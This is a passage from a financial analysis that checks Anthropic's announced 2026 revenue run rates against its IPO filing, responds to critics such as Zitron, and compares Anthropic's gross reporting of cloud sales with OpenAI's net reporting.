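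5. For March, first find where the curve from $19 billion to $30 billion stood on the 31st, which is $27.9 billion. The average for the month is then $23.1 billion, and sales are $1.97 billion.

The total is $4.02 billion, 15% less than Anthropic filed.

Most of the shortfall comes from the two-week lag in each run rate. The curve's value on a given day estimates sales 14 days earlier, so the first quarter's sales correspond to the stretch of the curve from 15 January to 14 April.

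The last eight of those days come after the $30 billion figure, so the calculation also needs the next run-rate figure. Anthropic said in its Series H fundraising announcement in May that its run rate had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month". The table uses an assumed date of 15 May.

| Part of the curve | Days | Average run rate | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January to 12 February | 29 | $12.1 billion | $0.96 billion |
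| 13 to 28 February | 16 | $16.4 billion | $0.72 billion |
| 1 March to 6 April | 37 | $24.1 billion | $2.44 billion |
| 7 to 14 April | 8 | $31.4 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Total | 90 | $19.5 billion | $4.81 billion |

This is within 2% of the filed figure, but such a close match is partly luck. Three of the assumptions could reasonably be different:

- The 12 February figure was probably about a week old when Anthropic published it. Leaving it out raises the estimate to $4.9 billion.
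- If the window behind the $30 billion closed on 31 March instead of 6 April, the estimate rises again, to $5.1 billion.
- The 14-day lag applies to usage-based sales, but Anthropic annualizes subscriptions from a monthly fee, which may be more up to date. If the fifth of revenue that comes from subscriptions has no lag, the original estimate falls to $4.65 billion.

The run rates imply first-quarter revenue of between $4.65 billion and $5.1 billion. The filed figure is near the bottom of that range.

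### How much the match proves

The first-quarter check is a weak test of the April figure, though a good one of the whole series of run rates, because most of the quarter's sales came before the period used to calculate the $30 billion figure. If the true run rate on 6 April had been only $25 billion, the same calculation would have given $4.5 billion for the quarter. That is about 5% below the accounts, too small a gap to be a clear failure given the assumptions involved.

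A better test of the April figure uses the accounts alone. First-quarter revenue works out to an average pace of $19 billion a year, centred on mid-February, and second-quarter revenue to $46 billion, centred on mid-May. If sales grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, their annual pace was about $31 billion on 6 April and about $27 billion in the middle of the preceding 28 days. The $27 billion estimate is the one to compare with Anthropic's $30 billion, though it is probably too low because the published run rates rose faster in the first half of the period from mid-February to mid-May than in the second. This test would reveal a large overstatement but could miss one of a few percent.

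Second-quarter revenue also rules out the possibility that Anthropic had picked an unusually good month. At the April pace, it would have recorded about $7.5 billion from April to June, but it recorded $11.6 billion. Revenue from April to September came to $28.5 billion, so by about 10 October Anthropic had probably earned $30 billion since the announcement, in about six months rather than the year implied by the run rate.

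The method also works for later quarters. The next table uses run rates of $65 billion on 31 July, $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion on 31 October.

| Quarter of 2026 | Estimate without the 14-day shift | Estimate with the shift | Filed revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.0 billion | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion |
| Second | $11.1 billion | $12.1 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Third | $16.5 billion | $17.1 billion | $16.96 billion |

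The filed figure lies between the two estimates every time, as one would expect if some of the revenue lags by less than 14 days. The second quarter fits least well, probably because the date in May is vague. The shifted estimate is $12.8 billion if the run rate crossed $47 billion on 1 May, and $11.6 billion if it crossed on 27 May.

All of this compares Anthropic's numbers with other numbers from Anthropic. The quarterly accounts for 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo noted. If the company had recorded sales that never happened, the run rate and the accounts could both include them and still agree. The check also cannot detect the effect of gross reporting if Anthropic treats cloud sales the same way in both. It does show that the company used the same set of sales for its announcements and its accounts, contrary to what its critics suspected.

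### Zitron's objection

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, was the most persistent of those critics. He set out his case in May, after The Wall Street Journal reported leaked figures of $4.8 billion for the first quarter and a forecast of $10.9 billion for the second. Much of *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (Zitron, 2026) is about costs, but Zitron thought "the real problems" were in the revenue.

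Zitron did a rougher version of the check above. He divided the run rates of $14 billion, $19 billion and $30 billion by 12 to get $1.17 billion for January, $1.58 billion for February and $2.5 billion for March. These add up to $5.25 billion, more than the leaked $4.8 billion. Zitron acknowledged that the choice of periods might explain the difference, and it does. The $14 billion came from a window that ran well into February, and the $30 billion may have included the first days of April. Dividing by 12 also scales 28 days of sales up to a month of more than 30 days, which overstates February in particular because it has only 28. The shifted curve gives $1.04 billion, $1.44 billion and $2.33 billion for the three months.

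Zitron's stronger argument rested on a sworn declaration by Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, in litigation over the government's labelling of the company as a supply-chain risk. Rao stated on 9 March that Anthropic had brought in revenue "exceeding $5 billion to date", as Zitron quotes him. The Information had already reported revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025 alone. Zitron argued that this left almost nothing for the years before 2025 and the first ten weeks of 2026, although the run rates implied billions for those ten weeks.

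Zitron considered the objection that "exceeding" $5 billion could mean any larger amount. He found this hard to believe because Rao was trying to persuade a judge that the label would do great damage, and so had every reason to make the business sound big. Zitron argued that if both the $5 billion and the leaked first-quarter figure were accurate, Anthropic had made over 90% of its lifetime revenue in a single quarter, and its earlier run rates were "completely imaginary".

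The filed accounts suggest a simple answer to a question that was reasonable to ask in May. Anthropic recorded $41 million in 2023, its first year of revenue, then $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025. The total is $5,012 million, just over $5 billion. Rao was probably giving lifetime revenue up to 31 December 2025, the end of the last full year for which the company had closed its books. A finance chief speaking under oath might well prefer that figure to one that included an estimate for an unfinished quarter.

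The words "to date" still don't fit well. Judging by the shifted curve, Anthropic had probably earned a further $3 billion by 9 March, so the true total was about $8 billion. Rao's statement was correct as a minimum but far too low as an up-to-date total. Zitron's mistake was to treat it as more reliable than all the other evidence. In the accounts, the first quarter of 2026 makes up 49% of Anthropic's lifetime revenue to the end of March, an unusually large share but far below 90%.

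Zitron also cited another blogger, FlyingPenguin, who added up the reported run rates from January 2025 to 3 March 2026 and got $6.66 billion. Zitron offered this as further evidence that the run rates were too high to be consistent with Rao's $5 billion. Filed revenue for 2025 plus the shifted estimate for the following nine weeks comes to about $7.2 billion, so the tally was, if anything, too low.

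Zitron also suggested that Anthropic might be counting money before it had earned it. For instance, a large customer might pay $50 million upfront for a year's tokens, and Anthropic might book all of it at once. He presented this as a guess, and the Journal had warned that it did not know which accounting methods lay behind the leak. US accounting rules require a company to spread such a payment over the period in which it provides the service. The filed first-quarter figure, prepared under those rules, is about 1.5% below the leaked one, so early booking could account for very little of the leaked figure.

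### The filing as evidence

Willison argued in May that lying about the run rate would be securities fraud, but companies have committed fraud despite the penalties. He also argued that the S-1 would reveal the real numbers anyway, and five months later it had.

Leaked figures for completed quarters were also within 2% of the filed ones, contrary to the warning in April that revenue numbers in the press seldom match later filings. The first-quarter figure of $4.8 billion, which Quartz (2026) also carried, was slightly high. The $10.9 billion forecast for the second quarter was about 6% too low. In August, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported what the company had told investors about that quarter, and the filed figure was $11.56 billion. In October the press reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter, and Anthropic filed $16.96 billion.

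Some critics remained unconvinced as the filing approached. In mid-October, Mark (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s $16.8B Q3 revenue and adjusted profit fail to settle IPO math* that Zitron still thought the numbers did not add up. A few days later, Matt Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, called on the Securities and Exchange Commission to stop Anthropic from going public. Scherer (2026) argued in *Block the IPO* that the commission had a legal basis to act because there was strong reason to distrust what the company told the public about its finances.

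Scherer contrasted Anthropic's disclosures with the audited statements that he said listed companies must publish every quarter, but US companies need an audit only for their annual accounts. He was right that a leak to a newspaper is no substitute for a filing. The filing became public six days later.

The S-1's figures stopped at 30 June, and some people immediately accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that 26 days was too short to prepare full third-quarter results to the standard of an S-1, and expected them in the next amendment. They appeared there on 2 November.

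The commission did not block the offering, but this is not evidence that the revenue was real. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime. All such prospectuses carry this notice. The assurance comes from investors' right to sue a company over false statements in a registration document, which covers the quarterly revenue in a way that it never covered a blog post about chips.

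The filing therefore settled the main dispute about April by showing that Anthropic was selling at about the pace it announced. Anyone who still thinks the $30 billion was invented has to argue that the company also falsified its registration statement, and the arguments Zitron and Scherer published before the filing don't come close to establishing that.

The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows. That implies an offer price of about $83, above the range of $70 to $78 given in the amendment two days earlier. Investors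 evidently believed the accounts, and they bought the shares even though the company's growth had just slowed sharply.

### Growth after April

The run rate kept climbing after April, but at a very uneven pace.

| Date | Run rate | Doubling time since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | over $30 billion | |
| May (15 May assumed) | $47 billion | 60 days |
| 31 July | over $65 billion | 165 days |
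| 30 September | about $71 billion | 480 days |
| 31 October | about $81 billion | 163 days |

The $65 billion comes from press reports and is a minimum, so growth in August and September may have been even slower. Ehsan calculated the September figure from the amended filing. Neither uncertainty changes the pattern, in which growth nearly stopped in late summer and picked up in October.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue in the accounts rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Growth also slowed in dollars, as Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. The dollar figures matter because percentage growth normally falls as a company gets bigger, even if it adds the same amount each quarter.

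Lower prices explain only a little of this. Adding back the roughly $600 million that Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts raises third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%, still far below 144%.

Most of the slowdown must have come from how much customers used Claude. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had compared poorly with its rivals' for a while. Users had disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned the data retention rules attached to Claude Fable, which Anthropic discussed in the S-1, and claims that AI use drops seasonally in the third quarter. He didn't estimate how much each of these had cost the company, and the published accounts don't give enough detail to do so. Weaker models and the season seem the most plausible main causes, because both can reverse quickly and growth recovered in October.

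Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raised a less favorable possibility, that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products was close to saturation. In that case, growth could be slower still in the fourth quarter. Williams was writing in late October, before Anthropic published the $81 billion figure, and left open whether exponential growth would resume instead. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up.

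The October figure supports Mowshowitz's view. The run rate rose by about 14% in one month, more than in the previous two months combined, which would be unusual in a saturated market. But the figure covers only 28 days, and the formula would give the same result if a few large customers had an unusually busy October.

Fourth-quarter revenue will be a better test. If the run rate stays at $81 billion until the end of December, Anthropic will record about $20 billion for the quarter. If the run rate keeps growing as it did in October, the total will be about $23 billion. A result close to $20 billion would therefore mean that growth had nearly stopped again, even though revenue would be nearly a fifth higher than in the third quarter. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to include the quarter in its annual accounts for 2026, and the audit of those accounts will be the first to cover its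 revenue from January to September.

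## Finding out who was paying and for what

Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's summary of the company's filings. In its April post, Anthropic gave only the number of businesses spending over $1 million a year, which did not show how much revenue came from its largest customers.

### The million-dollar customers

The April post gave almost no information about how concentrated sales were. If 1,000 customers spent $1 million each, they would account for $1 billion, a thirtieth of the $30 billion run rate, but if they spent an average of $15 million each, they would account for half of it. The post is consistent with both.

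Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* nonetheless presented the doubling of the customer count as a sign of "pricing power and genuine stickiness". The research firm PitchBook (2026) described the same customers by their annual contract value, which implies signed commitments, but Anthropic had described only their spending, scaled up to a year.

By September, Anthropic's existing business customers were together spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A customer whose spending grew that much at a steady rate would reach an annual pace of $1 million after paying only about $400,000 in the previous twelve months.

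The S-1 allows a better estimate of how much the biggest customers spend. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported that nearly 2,000 customers were paying $1 million or more a year, and 250 of them $10 million or more. Sacra gives the total for everyone above $100,000. Those 11,900 customers paid $26.1 billion in the twelve months to 30 September, or 74% of revenue. If both counts cover the same twelve months, the million-dollar customers' share can be narrowed down in three steps:

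1. Subtract 2,000 from 11,900. About 9,900 customers paid between $100,000 and $1 million.
2. Multiply 9,900 by each end of that range. Together these customers paid between $1 billion and $9.9 billion.
3. Subtract both results from $26.1 billion. The 2,000 million-dollar customers paid between $16.2 billion and $25.1 billion, which is 46% to 71% of Anthropic's revenue for the year.

The 2,000 customers paid at least eight times the $2 billion implied by the $1 million minimum. The 1,000 customers in the April post probably also accounted for far more than their combined minimum of $1 billion, a thirtieth of the run rate, though Anthropic has published nothing that shows how much.

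### The five largest customers

The top five customers accounted for a quarter of nine-month revenue, or $8.3 billion, which is an average of about $1.7 billion each. None accounted for more than 10% of revenue. The three big cloud platforms are almost certainly not among the five, because they handled nearly half of first-half sales, and at least one would have exceeded 10% if they were counted as customers. Anthropic seems to count the businesses that buy through the platforms instead.

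Azhar (2026) judged in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that customer concentration was not a major issue, and the trend supports this. The five largest customers supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue and must have supplied about 29% in the first half. If their share was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending grew by about 6% in the third, while all other customers' spending grew by more than 60%.

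Losing an average top-five customer would still cost Anthropic about $700 million a quarter at the third-quarter rate, slightly more than it lost to price cuts between the second and third quarters.

About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the 26% of revenue that did not come from the 11,900 larger ones. They paid an average of about $230 each over the year, a little less than the price of twelve months of Claude Pro, the cheapest individual plan Sacra listed.

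### Revenue by product

Anthropic's accounts divide revenue by how customers pay, which is only a rough guide to what they buy. In an article carried by Wallstreetcn, the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (2026) took the figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 from a note to the accounts. The third-quarter figures in the table come from subtracting the first-half figures from Sacra's nine-month totals.

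| Period | Billed by use | Subscriptions | Subscription share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.80 billion | $0.79 billion | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.06 billion | $3.22 billion | 20% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $13.2 billion | $3.7 billion | 22% |

The subscription column combines individual plans (Pro and Max) with business seats (Team and Enterprise). GeekPark concluded that individual subscribers brought in less than a fifth of first-half revenue, and possibly much less. That fits the forecast in EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT.

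EMARKETER also gave the common estimate that 80% of Anthropic's business came from enterprise clients. This happens to match the share billed by use in the first half, but the two measures differ because enterprise sales include business seats, which aren't billed by use, and exclude freelance programmers who pay per token.

Claude Code brings in both subscription and usage revenue, because some programmers use it through a subscription and others pay per token. Its run rate of more than $2.5 billion in February was about 18% of the company's total, but adding this to the subscription and usage figures would count it twice. The figure also leaves out a lot of programming, because other companies sell coding tools that run on Claude and Anthropic records their payments as ordinary use of its API. InterCapital described software engineering as the largest single use of Claude among its customers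 but gave no percentage.

### Why coding agents use so many tokens

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a programming task in many steps. It reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again when a test fails. Each step requires at least one call to the model. The model retains nothing between calls, so the agent has to resend the instructions, the files and the results so far with every call, dozens of times over a long task.

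The table compares the cost of a single chat question with that of a coding task at the autumn 2026 prices for Claude Opus 5.5, which Sacra lists as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The token counts are invented.

| | Chat question | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 50 |
| Input per call | 1,000 tokens | 70,000 tokens on average |
| Output per call | 500 tokens | 800 tokens |
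| Total tokens | 1,500 | 3.54 million |
| Cost | 1.4 cents | $14.80 |

Anthropic discounts input that the model has recently processed. Even if the discount reduced the input charge by 80%, the coding task would cost $3.60, over 250 times as much as the question.

Actual spending differs less, since office workers ask many questions and programmers don't run agents all day. GeekPark, citing the S-1, reported that Enterprise plan users who did not use Claude Code averaged less than $75 a month in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. GeekPark's summary of its article leaves out "top 5%", which wrongly suggests that the average Claude Code user spends 20 times as much as other users. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison, who described himself as a power user, put his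 own use at about $1,000 a month with each company at API prices.

At these rates, a business would spend $1 million a year on about 60 of the heaviest Claude Code users, or on more than 1,100 office workers who don't write code. The number of million-dollar customers could therefore double in two months without many large companies signing up.

### What caused the acceleration

Better coding agents probably explain more of the growth in early 2026 than new office tools or customers switching from rivals, though nobody has published a breakdown that would settle it.

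In the Epoch AI newsletter *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) suggested that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compared this with the launch of ChatGPT, which turned a niche technology into a mass product and raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023. Willison also thought the models released in November 2025 had made agents "genuinely useful".

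The timing fits, because Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed throughout 2025 and then jumped in the first quarter of 2026. Claude Code also grew faster than the company as a whole. Its run rate rose from $1 billion in November, according to InterCapital, to about $2.5 billion by 12 February. But Claude Code's own sales account for at most about 30% of the $5 billion increase in Anthropic's total run rate between the end of December and 12 February. If coding agents caused most of the rest, they did so through other companies' products and programmers' direct use of the API, and Anthropic has not published figures for either.

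Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, reported from the S-1 that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. This shows that customers switch to new models quickly, but not that the new models made them spend more. If every customer switched to the latest model and spent the same amount as before, the share would be 100% and revenue would not grow.

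The evidence for office tools is weaker. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, as a research preview in January 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". Claude Code was also a new research preview at that point, which makes it a low standard for comparison, and Anthropic gave no revenue figure for Cowork. The spending figures suggest a small effect on revenue. At $75 a month each, Anthropic would need about 2.2 million office users to add $2 billion to its run rate, which rose by $21 billion between December and April. According to Sacra, Deloitte had made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but even if all of them spent $75 a month, they would add only about $420 million.

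Most of Anthropic's new revenue must have been new spending on AI rather than spending moved from OpenAI, because OpenAI was growing too. You and Bye estimated that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic accounted for roughly $21 billion of that increase, which leaves about $4 billion for OpenAI. The split is approximate because the companies count cloud sales differently. Some customers did switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, and OpenAI might have won some of the new spending if Claude had been worse.

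You and Bye left open whether the acceleration was a one-off. If it came from coding agents crossing a single threshold, growth should fade once most programmers have adopted them. If later models open up other kinds of work, growth could jump again. The third-quarter slowdown fits the first possibility, but growth recovered in October, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from either change.

### Ramp's payments data

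Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes data on which AI companies its business customers pay. Axios reported in June that by this measure Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business customers in April. This is the best-known evidence that companies were switching, and it is useful because it comes from payments rather than from surveys or the AI companies.

It has several limitations:

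- Ramp sees only its own customers. If it has proportionally more young technology companies than the economy as a whole, the data will overstate the popularity of coding tools.
- A count of customers gives the same weight to a business with one $20 subscription and a business that spends $20 million.
- Businesses that buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft pay the cloud company, so Ramp may not be able to tell that they use Claude. This could hide a large part of Anthropic's sales.
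- A business that starts paying Anthropic may keep paying OpenAI. Sacra notes that companies often use both and move work between them as new models come out.

*Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, a secondary report, gives Ramp's figures as 34% for Anthropic and 32% for OpenAI, but describes the first as a share of corporate AI spending and the second as a share of subscriptions. Judging by the Axios report, both are probably shares of businesses. If so, Anthropic led by two percentage points among Ramp's customers, which is weak evidence of its share of spending.

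Other samples give very different results. The same article puts Anthropic's share at 89% of the tokens tracked by CostHawk. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put the company's share at 40% of business spending on language models and 54% of spending on coding. The survey found that the overall share had been 12% in 2023. This rise is more informative than any single percentage, because a bias that stays the same from year to year affects the trend less than the level.

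### Spending by existing customers

On 30 September 2025, Anthropic had about 950 customers that had each brought in more than $100,000 over the previous twelve months. A year later it had 11,900, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Many of the roughly 11,000 additional large customers were probably existing small customers whose bills had grown.

Net revenue retention measures this kind of growth by comparing what a group of customers pays now, including any that have cut back or left, with what the same group paid a year earlier. A result of 100% means the group's total spending has not changed. PitchBook estimated in June that Anthropic's figure was between 140% and 170%. The filed figure was about 900%, so existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year before. At that rate, a customer that had paid $12,000 would now pay $108,000 and join the 11,900.

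Lorica attributed the 900% to customers expanding from small starting points, which is surely part of the explanation. Anthropic also excluded Pro and Max subscribers, reasoning that fixed prices don't reflect the changes in spending it wanted to measure. Including them would probably lower the figure, because an individual on a $20 plan cannot increase spending ninefold without moving to the $200 plan.

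The figure is also little help in judging how much a typical customer's spending grew, because it measures total spending. Suppose 100 customers each paid $10,000 last year, for a total of $1 million. If 99 of them pay the same this year and one pays $8 million, net revenue retention is about 900%. Anthropic's revenue is not that concentrated, but five customers supply a quarter of it, so the median customer's spending could have grown much less than ninefold.

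Existing customers nevertheless supplied much of the growth. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, and nine times that is $12.4 billion. If Anthropic calculated retention from quarterly revenue, customers from a year earlier supplied at most $12.4 billion of the $17 billion it recorded in the third quarter of 2026, and newer customers and individual subscribers supplied at least $4.5 billion.

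### How durable the spending was

The capacity shortage in the spring of 2026 may have hidden some demand, but it also gave customers a reason to try a competitor. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that new usage limits had frustrated customers. Any business lost to competitors was small compared with the growth, since revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second.

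Complaints about cost also became common around that time. Axios reported on a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which found that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. Forrester wrote that some organizations had already cut back because of usage charges.

The S-1 suggests that AI bills were still small for large companies. Half of the Fortune 500 were paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and Fried reported that these payments made up less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. Few companies of that size would have needed to cut the bill to protect their profits, though a finance department may still object to one that has grown ninefold.

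Lower prices could reduce revenue even if no customer leaves. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in its filing that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer that switches would have to run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount. Programmers may well run that many more, because cheaper software gives companies a reason to build more of it. Lorica doubted that demand for other kinds of work would grow in the same way. An insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims, so sales to programmers may be a poor guide to later sales in other fields.

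Anthropic can also lose customers by competing with them. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its AI spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Anthropic might also choose to give up the 5–7% of revenue that came from customers who broke its rules. Fried reported that some outside experts attributed much of that revenue to distillation, in which a company queries a model on a huge scale and uses the answers to train its own.

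Kahn reported that Anthropic has tried to make its revenue more secure by offering discounted token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they can't cancel. These contracts would reduce the risk of a sudden fall in sales, but Anthropic earns less from each token sold under them.

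## Comparing Anthropic and OpenAI on the same basis

By the companies' own figures, Anthropic's run rate passed OpenAI's in the second half of March 2026. But if both had counted their sales through cloud platforms in full, OpenAI would still have been ahead when Anthropic announced its $30 billion run rate on 6 April.

OpenAI's run rate that spring was $24 billion or $25 billion, depending on the source. The Decoder reported $25 billion in March, when Anthropic's run rate was $19 billion. The Information estimated $24 billion in April, based on monthly revenue of about $2 billion. Rounding could explain most of the difference, because monthly revenue of $2.05 billion gives a run rate of $24.6 billion. Anthropic's headline figure of $30 billion was therefore $5 billion to $6 billion higher than OpenAI's. If Anthropic's run rate grew by a constant percentage each day from the end of February,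 it passed $24 billion around 19 March and $25 billion about three days later.

The two companies' annualizing formulas give almost the same result, so the dispute is about cloud sales.

### Principal and agent

Under US accounting rules, a company reports the full price of a sale as revenue only if it is the principal, meaning that it controls the product or service just before the customer gets it. Otherwise it is an agent and reports only its commission. A shop that buys a sofa for $400 and sells it for $500 has $500 of revenue. A website that takes a $60 commission on a $400 hotel stay has $60 of revenue, even if the whole $400 passes through its bank account.

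Control is harder to identify with software than with physical goods. The rules list three signs of it, none decisive alone: being mainly responsible for delivering the service, setting the price, and bearing the loss if goods go unsold.

Anthropic has a good case for being the principal. According to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's Chinese summary of what Reuters found in a confidential draft of the S-1, Anthropic sets the price of Claude on the cloud platforms, delivers the service and signs contracts directly with the customers. It has no inventory of tokens, but it bears a similar risk because it commits to much of its computing capacity in advance and has to pay for it whether or not customers use it.

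Collecting customers' payments doesn't make a platform the principal, just as it doesn't make a hotel booking website the principal, but it is the main argument for treating the platforms that way. At the end of 2025, Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google to collect 60% of the $909 million its customers owed.

OpenAI has a different arrangement with Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to customers of its cloud platform, Azure. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider of that service and records as revenue only its own 20% share of what customers pay.

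Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts seem to differ, so both companies may be right. The commission's letters to Anthropic should show how hard it pressed the company on this. The commission normally waits at least 20 business days after finishing a review to release such letters, so they are unlikely to appear before mid-December.

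### A $100 sale in each company's books

When a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and counts Amazon's cut as a sales and marketing expense. Reuters calculated from the draft S-1 that Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google in 2025, or about $16 per $100 of sales.

A second customer buys $100 of OpenAI's models through Azure. Microsoft keeps $80, and OpenAI records revenue of $20.

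A third customer buys $100 of OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI records the full $100, although it had agreed to give Microsoft 20% of its revenue. So OpenAI also counts some money that it passes on to a partner.

| | Claude through Amazon or Google | OpenAI's models through Azure | OpenAI's models bought directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue recorded | $100 | $20 | $100 |
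| Partner's share recorded as an expense | $16 | none | $20 |
| Left before other costs | $84 | $20 | $80 |

The $84 in the first column looks much better than the $20 in the second, but Anthropic still has to pay for the computers that run Claude. Microsoft provides the computers for Azure sales, so OpenAI has few costs to pay out of its $20.

Anthropic and OpenAI may keep similar amounts from a sale. The Information reported that about half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon had gone to Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*. Gross profit here means revenue minus the cost of running the models on Amazon's servers. If the $16 fee is half the gross profit on a $100 sale, the gross profit is $32, the servers cost $68, and Anthropic keeps $16. This is a rough estimate, because the $16 is an average for Amazon and Google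 and the one-half applies to Amazon alone. Still, it suggests that Anthropic can report five times as much revenue as OpenAI on a sale that leaves it with slightly less money.

### Two different uses of $8 billion

On 10 April, Albergotti reported in Semafor that OpenAI's run rate would be up to $8 billion higher if the company counted partner sales in full. That would put it at $32 billion to $33 billion, ahead of Anthropic's $30 billion.

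Two days later Denise Dresser, OpenAI's new revenue chief, also used the figure of $8 billion in a memo to employees. She called Anthropic's run rate "inflated" and objected to how it counted sales through Amazon and Google, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo* reported that OpenAI believed the overstatement was about $8 billion. Subtracting that from Anthropic's $30 billion leaves $22 billion, below OpenAI's $24 billion.

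Albergotti's source added $8 billion to OpenAI's figure, while Dresser subtracted $8 billion from Anthropic's. Making both adjustments would give $22 billion for Anthropic and $32 billion for OpenAI, which is wrong because it counts Anthropic's revenue net and OpenAI's gross, the reverse of the original mismatch. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* instead gave $8 billion as Anthropic's entire run rate.

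Albergotti's figure is consistent with the 20% share. If customers were buying $10 billion a year of OpenAI's models through Azure, OpenAI would record $2 billion and leave out $8 billion. Asplund (2026), in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, made a slightly higher estimate for the research firm Sacra, putting OpenAI's revenue from Azure at 10% of its $25 billion run rate, or $2.5 billion. That implies $12.5 billion of sales to customers, which would raise OpenAI's total to $35 billion.

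Dresser's figure is harder to explain. If 47% of Anthropic's sales went through cloud platforms, as in 2025, those sales were running at about $14 billion a year in April. For $8 billion of that to be fees, the platforms would have had to keep 57 cents of every dollar, more than three times the average for 2025.

Anthropic's run rate does fall by exactly $8 billion if a third of it, or $10 billion, came through the platforms and Anthropic could count only 20 cents of each dollar, as OpenAI does with Azure. It isn't clear that Dresser calculated it this way, but it would be a poor comparison, because Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Under net reporting, Anthropic would count the share left after the platform's fee. That share was 84 cents of each dollar in 2025.

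If counting payments to partners overstates revenue, OpenAI should also deduct Microsoft's 20% share of its direct sales, which would reduce its run rate to between $19 billion and $20 billion. OpenAI could reasonably reply that this share is an ordinary business cost rather than a sales commission, because Microsoft doesn't sell those products. But Anthropic calls Amazon's fee a cost of doing business too.

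Anthropic did not immediately comment on the memo. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had made the same complaint to investors. Anthropic responded that it followed established accounting practice and was the principal in these sales.

Dresser also claimed that OpenAI's figures were closer to the standard it would have to meet as a public company. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Morningstar that neither company was reporting "on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit". He was right that a run rate is not an audited number, but Anthropic's gross reporting of cloud sales has held up. An S-1 must include audited annual accounts, and Anthropic's 2025 accounts count those sales in full.

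### Putting both companies on one basis

A fair comparison changes one company's figure to match the other's method.

1. Choose gross or net.
2. For a gross comparison, leave Anthropic alone and work out how much OpenAI's partners sold. Divide the amount OpenAI recorded by 0.2 to get the full sales.
3. Add the part OpenAI left out, which is four dollars for every dollar it recorded.
4. For a net comparison, leave OpenAI alone and subtract the platforms' fees from Anthropic's figure.

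In September, a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net reporting would reduce its revenue by about 6–10%. The same reduction would lower April's $30 billion run rate to $27–28 billion. The table shows this figure alongside the other three versions.

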